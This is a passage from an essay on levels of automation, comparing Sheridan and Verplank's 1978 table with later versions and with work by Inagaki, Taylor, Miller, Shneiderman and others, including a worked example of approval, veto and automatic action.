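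Inagaki describes two terms from 1980s work on electronic warfare. Under "executive logic", which he places at level 5, the computer carries out the steps leading up to a decision and then needs the person's approval. Under "emergency logic", which he places at level 7 or higher, the automation starts without any human involvement. Neither term covers the veto at level 6.

The Aegis combat system, which defends warships, has a similar gap in the modes that Inagaki lists. In its "automatic special" mode, the system prepares the weapon but an operator has to press the fire button. In its fully automated mode, it defends the ship by itself, because the operator may not have time to complete the necessary actions. A veto window would not help much in that situation. A half-second window would move this mode from level 7 or above to level 6 on the later lists, but the crew would be no better off.

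### Where final authority ends

Billings and the cognitive engineer David Woods were among those who argued for human-centred automation, the principle that a human operator must remain the final authority and that only the operator may decide when and how the division of work changes. Inagaki compares this principle with the 1992 list and concludes that the operator keeps final authority up to level 5, and that level 6 and above violate it.

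He found the principle reasonable but doubted that it was best at all times, so he did not conclude that they should always stop at level 5. He drew on an argument by William Rouse, one of the first researchers to study automation that adapts to its user. People most need help when they are busiest, which is when they have the least attention to spare for instructing and monitoring a computer. Someone with enough time to do that could probably have done the task with little help. An approval request therefore adds work when people are busiest.

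Experiments that Inagaki reviews support both sides. One group of researchers compared executive with emergency logic and found a slight disadvantage when the computer took over by itself. Another found that leaving the choice to people might be less beneficial when the workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly. Tired participants were also less likely to switch on automation when they were supposed to use it. That is a problem for level 5, because fatigue makes people less likely to give approval as well as worse at the task.

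Inagaki applies the levels both to deciding whether to carry out an action, such as closing a valve, and to deciding whether to transfer a function from the person to the computer. A pilot who chooses when to switch on the autopilot has final authority over the transfer, even if the autopilot then adjusts the controls at level 7 or above. Anyone who says the person has lost final authority therefore has to specify which decision they mean.

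### Engine failure on the runway

Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during take-off. The pilots should stop if the aircraft is below V1, the speed at which they must commit to taking off, and otherwise take off and make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but they have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide, and begin to close the throttles.

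Inagaki built a probabilistic model of this decision in which a sensor can raise a false alert. The pilot can also misunderstand the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may feel like an engine failure, or can hesitate to judge the alert true or false. Wrong and late decisions cause losses that depend on the circumstances. For each way of assigning authority, he calculated the expected loss after an alert by multiplying the loss from each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

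He found that the pilot should have authority far below V1, and that the computer should have it close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation. This makes sense because a pilot who hesitates at low speed still has enough runway left to stop, while one who hesitates near V1 may stop too late.

Under the model, changing the display could also keep the pilot in charge throughout. The message "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. A display could instead show "Abort" or "Go". Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this idea in experiments published in 1999 and found that the improved display alone did not make decisions as accurate as passing authority between the person and the computer did.

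The proof's case for giving the computer authority near V1 depends mainly on the assumption that pilots hesitate. The result also does not favour level 6 in particular. With one or two seconds available for the whole decision, a veto window would use up time the computer needs to stop the aircraft, so a computer in charge near V1 would probably have to be at level 7 or above.

### A broken tube and a warning to pull up

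In a second study, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) compared the three levels directly. In a pressurized water reactor, a steam generator passes heat from the reactor's coolant to separate water, which becomes steam. When one of its tubes breaks, operators follow an emergency procedure of seven steps, each with several smaller ones. The study covered the part in which the operators shut off the coolant in a particular pipe. This requires sending the command to close a valve, operating the valve and checking that it has closed.

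They drew these tasks as a network, assigned each one to the operator or the automation, and analysed the network at levels 5, 6 and 7. At level 5, the operator has one task for permitting the automation to start and another for stopping it. The researchers then simulated the work many times, varying the reliability of the operator and the automation. The software estimated mental workload using a theory of how tasks interfere when they draw on the same mental resources.

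Level 6 had the shortest expected completion time, and level 7 gave the best results for workload. Level 6 was faster than level 5 because the automation did not have to wait for permission. Inagaki does not explain why it was also faster than level 7, but a person who hears about an action in advance may be able to catch a mistake before it takes time to correct. Level 7 probably reduced workload because it left no proposals to check.

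A designer who wants the valve closed quickly would choose a different level from one worried about overloading the operator. The study covered one part of one procedure and used simulated operators, so it does not show that vetoes are generally faster than automatic action.

Inagaki's other example of level 6 is a system for combat aircraft that prevents collisions with the ground. When it predicts a collision, it warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot makes a vigorous avoidance manoeuvre, the computer does nothing more. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

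This is an odd kind of veto, because the pilot prevents the automatic pull-up by making much the same manoeuvre herself. In Inagaki's description, a pilot who thinks the warning is wrong and carries on gets the pull-up anyway. The case for acting without a response is unusually good here, because a pilot who does not react to the approaching ground may well be unconscious or disoriented, and a needless climb usually does much less harm than a crash. The controller who fails to answer her tool, by contrast, is more likely to be busy, and an unwanted turn could put an aircraft in danger.

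### Level 6.5

Inagaki's 2003 chapter uses Sheridan's ten levels unchanged, but Inagaki and his colleagues had proposed an extra one in the late 1990s. At level 6.5, the computer tells the person what it is going to do, as at level 6, but then does it without allowing time for a veto, as at level 7.

They wanted to avoid automation surprises in emergencies where safety requires the computer to act. In an automation surprise, operators do not understand what the automation is doing, why, or what it will do next. A car that announces "braking" as it begins to brake gives the driver no choice, but the driver can brace and is less likely to mistake the braking for a fault.

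An announcement does not prevent every conflict. In 1994 an Airbus crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after the pilot accidentally ordered the computer to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot then tried to land. The computer treated his downward push as a disturbance and corrected for it, so he pushed harder. According to Inagaki, the pilot knew which mode the autopilot was in but did not follow the right procedure to cancel it. Hearing the computer's plan again would have helped him little, because he needed an effective way to stop it.

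### PACT and the pilot's contract

R. M. Taylor, a British researcher who worked on decision aids for fast jets, developed a scheme with fewer levels, called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). The acronym is also a pun, because the pilot makes a kind of contract with the computer about each task. PACT has a mode in which the pilot does everything, four numbered levels of assistance, and an automatic mode.

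| PACT | What the computer does | What the pilot can do | Nearest of Sheridan's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| commanded | nothing | has full control | 1 |
| 1, at call | advises if the pilot asks | has full control | 2 to 4, on request |
| 2, advisory | advises | accepts the advice or not | 4 |
| 3, in support | advises, and acts if authorized | authorizes the action | 5 |
| 4, direct support | acts unless the pilot revokes the action | revokes the action | 6 |
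| automatic | acts by itself | interrupts | 7 or above |

Approval and veto are levels 3 and 4 in PACT, as they are on the "act" scale that Proud and colleagues made for NASA. The match with Sheridan's list is only approximate, especially in the last row, where the pilot can still interrupt the automatic mode. At Sheridan's levels 7 to 10, the person has no right to interrupt.

PACT states both the pilot's authority and the computer's freedom to act at each level. This partly restores the 1978 table, which had a separate column for the person. The pilot can also set different levels for different tasks in advance. For example, she might want the computer to release decoys against a missile unless she revokes the action, but to ask before changing the route. If she chose the veto arrangement herself, it is hard to say that she has simply given up authority.

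### Whether a veto preserves authority

Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, developed this idea for the US Air Force by comparing automation with a subordinate. Miller describes seven kinds of authority that a supervisor can delegate, from least to most: none, monitoring, recommending, approval, override, informing and full authority. Approval and override correspond to Sheridan's levels 5 and 6, and informing to level 7.

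Under override, the subordinate may go ahead, perhaps after an agreed delay, but the supervisor "retains the right to step in and override any or all" of the plan. Once the subordinate only has to inform the supervisor, the supervisor can no longer approve or override anything. On Miller's account, the supervisor therefore loses control over the action between levels 6 and 7, one step later than on Inagaki's.

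Their disagreement comes from two different rights, the right to have nothing happen without one's consent and the right to prevent something. A person has both at level 5, only the right to prevent at level 6, and neither at level 7. Inagaki treats the right of consent as necessary for final authority. But an editor who tells the printer to start at six unless she telephones has not given up control of the newspaper, because she has decided what her silence will mean and her "no" is still final if she calls.

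Miller admits that the supervisor may not manage to intervene in time, and that a late intervention could make the system unstable. These difficulties might rule out override for some systems. Miller's case is therefore strongest under the 1978 wording, which guaranteed enough time, and weaker under the later wordings, which allow a window too short for anyone to use. In that case, the supervisor has formal authority but can't exercise it, and Inagaki is right about the practical result.

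Miller also doubts that authority changes hands all at once. A supervisor who has to approve every plan has still delegated the planning, and delegation would have no benefit if the subordinate had no authority at all. A drone operator might keep approval over the take-off, give the computer full authority over the route to the target, and want only a recommendation for the photographs.

Miller's own software, Playbook, shows how easily the line between approval and veto can blur. An operator gives it a general order, such as flying over a target, and it works out a plan, which it submits for approval either before or while carrying it out. When it asks during execution, the plan continues even if the operator doesn't respond, so the operator's power is much closer to a veto than to approval.

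### A worked example

To illustrate the trade-off with imaginary figures, suppose that 5% of a computer's proposals are wrong, the operator answers in time in 80% of cases, and 90% of those answers are correct. Suppose also that these probabilities are independent and the same at all three levels, and that nothing happens when she rejects a proposal.

Out of 1,000 proposals, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. She answers 80% of each group, so she considers 760 right proposals and 40 wrong ones. She approves 90% of the right ones and rejects 90% of the wrong ones:

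| Operator's response | Right proposals | Wrong proposals |
|---|---|---|
| approves | 684 | 4 |
| rejects | 76 | 36 |
| does not answer in time | 190 | 10 |
| total | 950 | 50 |

At level 5 the computer carries out only the proposals in the first row. At level 6 it also carries out those in the third row, and at level 7 it carries out all of them.

| Level | Right action | Wrong action | No action |
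|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.4% | 0.4% | 31.2% |
| 6 | 87.4% | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| 7 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The share of right actions is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.684 at level 5 and 0.95 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.874 at level 6, where the added 0.2 is the share of cases in which the operator does not respond. The share of wrong actions is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.004 at level 5 and 0.05 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.014 at level 6.

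In Clark's online summary of the article by Parasuraman and colleagues, the level 5 computer acts if nobody intervenes. Under that reading, a level 5 system would have the level 6 figures and carry out 14 wrong actions in 1,000 instead of 4.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 adds 190 right actions and 10 wrong ones, or 19 right actions for each wrong one. If doing nothing counts as neutral, level 6 is better than level 5 as long as a wrong action does less than 19 times as much harm as a right action does good. Moving from level 6 to level 7 adds 76 right actions and 36 wrong ones, so level 7 is better only if that ratio is below about 2.1. With these figures, approval is best for actions where a mistake would do great harm, such as firing a missile, and acting without a veto is best where a mistake would do little harm. The veto is best for cases in between.

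The answer rate does not affect these break-even points, but it changes the results at levels 5 and 6 a great deal:

| Operator answers in time | Level 5: right / wrong / none | Level 6: right / wrong / none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.5% / 0.5% / 14.0% | 85.5% / 0.5% / 14.0% |
| 80% | 68.4% / 0.4% / 31.2% | 87.4% / 1.4% / 11.2% |
| 40% | 34.2% / 0.2% / 65.6% | 91.2% / 3.2% / 5.6% |
| 0% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 100.0% | 95.0% / 5.0% / 0.0% |

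Level 6 produces the same results as level 5 if the operator always answers, and the same results as level 7 if she never does. It is therefore hard to predict what a system will do from the number 6 alone. A system that gives the operator "plenty of time" should be near the top row, while one that gives her "a restricted time" could be in any row. A designer can move a system from one row to another by shortening the veto window, without changing its level.

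The assumption that she answers equally often at both levels is doubtful. At level 5 the work stops until she answers, which gives her a reason to respond. At level 6 the work continues, and she may become complacent if the computer is usually right. If her answer rate falls from 80% at level 5 to 40% at level 6, the share of wrong actions rises from 0.4% to 3.2%, rather than to the 1.4% expected if her answer rate stayed at 80%.

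At level 5, the operator may approve proposals without checking them. If she approves every proposal she answers, the computer takes the right action in 76% of cases and a wrong one in 4%. That is almost three times as many wrong actions as with the careful operator at level 6, although by Inagaki's definition only the operator at level 5 has final authority.

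## What critics and AI authors argue with

Critics of the ten levels usually cite the 1978 report, but most of them argue with a later text. Some reproduce the 2000 list or the official levels for self-driving cars, and others object to the whole idea of levels without reproducing any. An objection can therefore be right about the text the critic used but wrong about Sheridan and Verplank's original table.

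### A list in which only the computer acts

Johnson and colleagues printed the 2000 list, redrew one row of the 1978 table, and argued that the detail lost between the two matters. Every line in their copy of the list begins with "The computer", which completes the unfinished sentences and makes the person's absence easier to see.

Johnson and colleagues wanted designers to begin with interdependence, meaning the ways the person and the robot rely on each other, rather than with the question of how autonomous the robot should be. A survey of human-robot interaction had called the level of autonomy perhaps the most "human-centered" use of the idea of autonomy. Johnson and colleagues found this odd, because a level describes how independent the robot is.

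One complaint is that the levels mix task work with teamwork. Finding options, selecting one and starting the action are task work, which one party can do alone. Asking for options, approving an action and reporting on it are teamwork, because each involves a second party. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 table and the 2000 list both mix the two, although they are easier to separate in the 1978 table's columns.

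Johnson and colleagues also denied that the levels form an order. If the computer that controls the undersea arm works out five grips and shows the operator two, she makes the choice, so the computer's level is low, but it has already ruled out three grips that she never saw. The 1978 wording of level 2 permits this, because the computer only has to find the options. The 2000 wording requires the computer to offer "a complete set" at level 2, which prevents the problem there but not at level 3, where the computer narrows the options. The labels "high" and "low" appear in the 2000 table, which Sheridan co-wrote, but Johnson and colleagues blamed authors who reproduce the short list for adding them.

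The same level can also look like three different amounts of autonomy. A machine at level 6 of ten sounds semi-autonomous. If autonomy means managing without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does in a room, the machine is fully autonomous because it does all the task work. But it has no autonomy in the sense of freedom from outside control, because a person starts and directs the activity. Both tables have "automation" in their titles, so this confusion comes from the designers who replaced that word with "autonomy".

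A machine's rating also depends on how large the task is. Johnson and colleagues mention the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US contest in which driverless vehicles had to find their way round a course. Some entries could follow the road but could not deal with traffic. They could be called semi-autonomous, or fully autonomous if the task is defined as following an empty road. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The 1978 table avoids this problem because its title limits it to one elemental step. The title of the 2000 table mentions decisions and the selection of actions but sets no such limit.

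As an alternative, Johnson and colleagues added two columns to their redrawn row, one for what the person needs from the computer and one for what the computer needs from the person. An operator about to approve a grip needs the computer's reasons and its confidence as well as the proposal. The computer needs her preferences and any constraints on the activity as well as her approval. Some of these needs are "soft", meaning the job can be finished without them, as with a colleague's remark that he is running late. The 1978 table comes closer to what they wanted than the 2000 list, but still falls far short. Its arrows show that approval comes before the computer starts, but not what the operator must know to approve sensibly.

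### Human control as a separate measure

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, calls the scale "mind-limiting" in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) because it runs along one line from human control to computer automation, so every gain in automation means some loss of human control. He admits that he had printed the same line in his own textbooks. His caption for the ten levels names Sheridan and Verplank but credits the summary to the 2000 article, so he is criticizing the later text under the earlier authors' names.

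He gets some things wrong about both the 1978 report and the 2000 article. He writes that computer autonomy was a central goal of the 1978 levels, but Sheridan and Verplank included level 10 to complete the range and recommended modest computer help. He describes the four types of automation as a refinement that critics suggested, but Sheridan was one of the three people who proposed them in 2000. He also thinks that, even after this refinement, the message is still that designers should aim for full automation. But a designer who followed the 2000 article could choose a high level of automation for collecting data and a low one for decisions.

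A better objection is Shneiderman's point that more automation need not mean less control. His example is a surgical robot, which adds automation but gives the surgeon finer control, allowing more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach. Like the undersea operator who chooses a grip and leaves the movement to the computer, the surgeon fits level 1 of the 1978 table but has no level on the 2000 list. Shneiderman's objection therefore applies more to the 2000 list than to the 1978 table.

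He replaces the line with two axes, one for human control and one for automation. The table lists his examples beside the ten levels, but he did not make the placements in the last column.

| Human control | Automation | Shneiderman's examples | Place on the ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | surgical robots | level 1 in 1978, none in 2000 |
| low | high | airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers | level 7 or above |
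| high | low | cycling, playing the piano, baking | level 1 |
| low | low | mousetraps, land mines | level 10 |

A mousetrap springs without asking anyone and sends no report, so its one decision belongs at the top of the scale, although Shneiderman rates its automation low. The levels rank who decides, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. This supports his view that one number cannot measure both control and automation, but it also means that the levels do not by themselves tie the two together, as he fears they do.

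For a single action, though, more automation does mean less human control. An operator has less control over a valve if the computer may close it without her consent. Shneiderman accepts this loss of control for airbags, where nobody has time to intervene. A designer can avoid the trade-off only by automating some other part of the work. For example, an air traffic controller's tool can predict collisions while the controller still chooses and speaks the instruction. The 2000 model allows this, so Shneiderman's objection is strong against the ten lines copied alone but much weaker against the article they came from.

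He also describes interlocks, which stop people from making dangerous mistakes. Pilots cannot engage reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven keeps its door locked above 600°F. Sheridan's lists all allow the person to veto the computer, but none has a level for the reverse, and both tables have this gap. One can call the oven's refusal an action and put it at level 7 or above, but that level would then describe the person only as someone who learns about the refusal.

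Shneiderman's example of excessive automation shows another gap in the scale. Boeing's 737 MAX had a system, MCAS, that could act on the controls, and by his account its designers believed it could not fail. The manual did not mention it, and the pilots had no training in overriding it. Levels 7 to 9 specify whether a computer reports an action, but no level in either table specifies whether the person knows that the computer exists.

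Shneiderman says the list still guides much of the AI community. As evidence, he cites the US Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) levels for self-driving cars and complaints by other critics, including a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board judged levels of autonomy "unproductive" as the scientific grounding for a development roadmap. That is a fair complaint about people who plan research as a progression from level to level, but it does not apply to the 1978 table, which describes ways of making one decision. Sheridan wrote a separate list of stages to describe the development of telerobots.

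Johnson and Shneiderman both object that the list draws attention away from the person, but they disagree about what should replace it. Johnson and his co-authors want machines to be more like teammates. Shneiderman explicitly rejects this, saying that computers are not "teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He wants people to operate highly automated devices, as they do cameras and lifts, and to remain responsible for the result. A designer could use the 1978 columns for either purpose, since they record what each party does without implying that the computer is a colleague.

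### Levels for self-driving cars

Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, criticize the SAE's levels of driving automation, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted. They cite the 1978 report as the origin of the idea but do not print its ten levels. The SAE scale runs from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car does. Its numbers do not correspond to those of the 1978 scale. At level 2 of the SAE scale, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, whereas at level 2 of the 1978 scale, the computer only offers options.

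Canellas and Haga, who had both researched automation in aviation and military operations, begin with the death of Walter Huang, an engineer whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018. Tesla said he could not have been paying attention to the road. Canellas and Haga think such accidents are foreseeable. They compare the driver to someone on a two-person team where only the other member has the instructions, but who may have to finish the job without notice and takes all the blame if it fails.

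Their argument about level 2 depends on the definition they quote, which requires the driver to do whatever the car does not, decide when it is appropriate to use the system, and take over immediately when necessary. This leaves the driver mostly watching, which people do badly for long periods. A driver who has had little to do may then suddenly have to do all the driving.

They also say that the driving levels focus solely on what the automation can do. This is true of the names, such as "Partial Driving Automation", but the definition of level 2 gives the driver more duties than the car. The definition does not cover how the car should help the driver carry out those duties. The 1978 table has a requirement of this kind at level 6, where the human must get ample notice. The 2000 list weakened that requirement, so it is closer to the driving levels on this point.

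Canellas and Haga's case is hard to apply to either table, because driving is continuous and the ten levels describe separate decisions. A car at level 2 of the driving scale makes many small steering corrections without asking, which would be level 7 or above on the 1978 table, but the driver can override any of them, so no single level describes the whole system. This limits what critics can infer about Sheridan's scale from crashes.

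The SAE says that its taxonomy "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". Canellas and Haga reply that in many US states, level 2 was the highest level of automation allowed without formal regulation. Under the standard, manufacturers assign a level according to what they intend the feature to do, without any measurement. A company's own classification could therefore affect which rules applied to its cars. People who publish a descriptive scale cannot control such uses, but they can make misuse harder by printing the scale's limits beside the levels.

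### Kaber's paper and the replies

In March 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on the subject. A short *Preface to the Special Issue on Advancing Models of Human–Automation Interaction* (2018) introduces a paper by David Kaber, who designed the 1999 scale with Endsley, and a set of replies. The title of Kaber's paper includes "types and levels of automation", the phrase from the 2000 article. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, a trade-press account of the issue, Kaber traced the approach to Sheridan and Verplank.

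Kaber considered several criticisms, including that designers should not use some levels at all, that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and that they do not address the right design question. The point about responsibility applies to both of Sheridan's tables. At level 5, they show that a person approved the action, but not whether that person or the computer's designer should answer for a bad proposal. Kaber wanted researchers to keep using levels but describe how people respond at each one, and he tried this on the SAE's scale. In his version of its level 3, the driver has more to do in navigating, monitoring the surroundings and stepping in.

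Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had studied operators in realistic simulators for twenty years, wrote the harshest reply. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they argue that models based on levels do not predict how people perform in complex work. Their main evidence comes from a meta-analysis, a study that combines earlier results, by Onnasch and others (2014). Only four of its 18 experiments had participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at those four and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators.

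They used a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. A value of 1 means that the outcome always rose with automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that it had no consistent direction. These are the results for routine performance of the main task:

| Participants | Correlation |
|---|---|
| military personnel working outside their expertise | −0.816 |
| active-duty military personnel, futuristic task | 0 |
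| air traffic controllers | 0 |
| airline pilots | 1 |
| nuclear plant operators | 0 |

A designer could predict little from this column. The operators' situation awareness improved with a large effect as the procedures became more automated, although researchers usually worry that automation reduces it. Jamieson and Skraaning concede that the levels may predict performance in simple work, and add that the meta-analysis would probably look better without the professionals.

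The evidence against the predictions is also thin. It comes from only five experiments with different tasks, and a zero may only mean that an experiment had too few participants to detect a difference. An experiment with just two degrees of automation can hardly give anything but −1, 0 or 1, so the column may look more extreme than the underlying results. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves had doubts about the ranking method. They show that nobody had demonstrated the predictions for professionals in complex work, but the level of automation may still make a difference there.

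They also give two cases of practitioners who tried levels and gave them up. In one, several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a rigid hierarchy. But pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently and in different combinations. The airlines found that the hierarchy did not exist and rewrote their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination. These were the airlines' own levels, of the coarse kind Gawron describes, so their failure is weak evidence against a table for single decisions.

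In the other case, Clinton Chapman of the oil services company Schlumberger presented Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 levels, alongside Endsley and Kaber's, at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling. A technical group on drilling had discussed them over five or six meetings. When Chapman asked whether anyone found the concept useful, nobody said yes. Jamieson asked him whether he had understood correctly, and Chapman replied that it was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. The sample was small, but these people had reason to want such a tool and had spent time on it.

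Jamieson and Skraaning criticize the theory of levels of automation as a whole, which is broader than either of Sheridan's tables and older than both. They date it to the Fitts report of 1951 and joke that its infancy has lasted 65 years. Their criticism that the theory's predictions have failed applies to the 2000 article, whose main criterion for choosing a level is its expected effect on the operator, but not to the 1978 table, which Sheridan and Verplank did not use to predict workload or performance.

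They also list questions that research on levels of automation had not addressed, which came up when they helped plan a highly automated nuclear plant. Should operators deal with many separate automated agents or with one agent that represents them all? Should one crew member talk to it privately, or should the whole crew hear? Neither of Sheridan's tables helps with these questions, because both cover only one person and one computer.

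Kaber (2019) later summarized nine of the replies in a lecture, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*. According to the lecture, Endsley still found levels useful but made them one variable in a larger model, together with interface design. Catherine Burns thought they might not be sufficient when systems develop quickly. Neelam Naikar objected that a level records "who does what" and not "who can do what". For example, if either the controller or the tool could order a turn, the levels in both tables show only which one currently does, not that the other could take over.

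Miller said discrete levels can reveal some links between automation and performance but leave out details of how people and machines negotiate a task. John Lee proposed analysing the whole network of people and machines in which a car or aircraft operates. Cummings thought levels were useful in design only for classifying systems, which is close to what Sheridan claimed for the 1978 table.

Kaber then ordered the proposals by the stage of a system's life at which they apply. His own scale with Endsley comes at the start, when designers consider which divisions of work are feasible, and methods such as Johnson's come later, when they have prototypes to test. This is a sensible use for a list of possibilities. But his summary leaves out two replies that offered no method to place in this sequence. Jamieson and Skraaning wanted researchers to consider rejecting levels, and Sheridan doubted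 that a science of dividing work was achievable.

### Sheridan's answers

Sheridan has answered critics of the scale in three ways, none of which defends its wording. The best known is his remark that readers had taken the descriptions "more seriously than were expected", which Johnson and colleagues cite from his *Function allocation* (2000). They connect it with the extension of the scale to whole systems, while Shneiderman reads it as an expression of concern. The remark appeared in the same year as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's article, so it cannot be a response to what readers later did with that article's list.

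In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan mentions the complaint that the levels came without guidance on using them in design, and replies that this "was never intended in the original paper". The 1978 report largely supports him. Sheridan and Verplank gave no rule for choosing among the levels, and their preference for modest computer help would not settle a choice between level 4 and level 6.

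The reply covers only "the original paper", not the 2000 article. In that article, Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as "an objective basis" for deciding how far to automate. Sheridan co-wrote this guide to choosing levels in the same year that he said people took the levels too seriously.

One can defend the article on the grounds that its ten levels only describe the options and its criteria provide the guidance, so a designer who treats the levels as advice has misread it. This answers the complaint that the levels alone give no guidance, but not Jamieson and Skraaning's doubt that anyone can predict the effects on which the criteria depend. The distinction would also not be obvious to an ordinary reader of an article about how much to automate.

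He went further in the 2018 exchange. Canellas and Haga quote him as saying that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and that the US categories for cars are not appropriate to their context. EE World quotes his view that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error. These views are hard to reconcile with "an objective basis" for choosing, unless he changed his mind in the intervening eighteen years.

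His co-author Wickens argued instead that researchers could address some of Kaber's doubts by simplifying parts of the degree-of-automation model and elaborating others.
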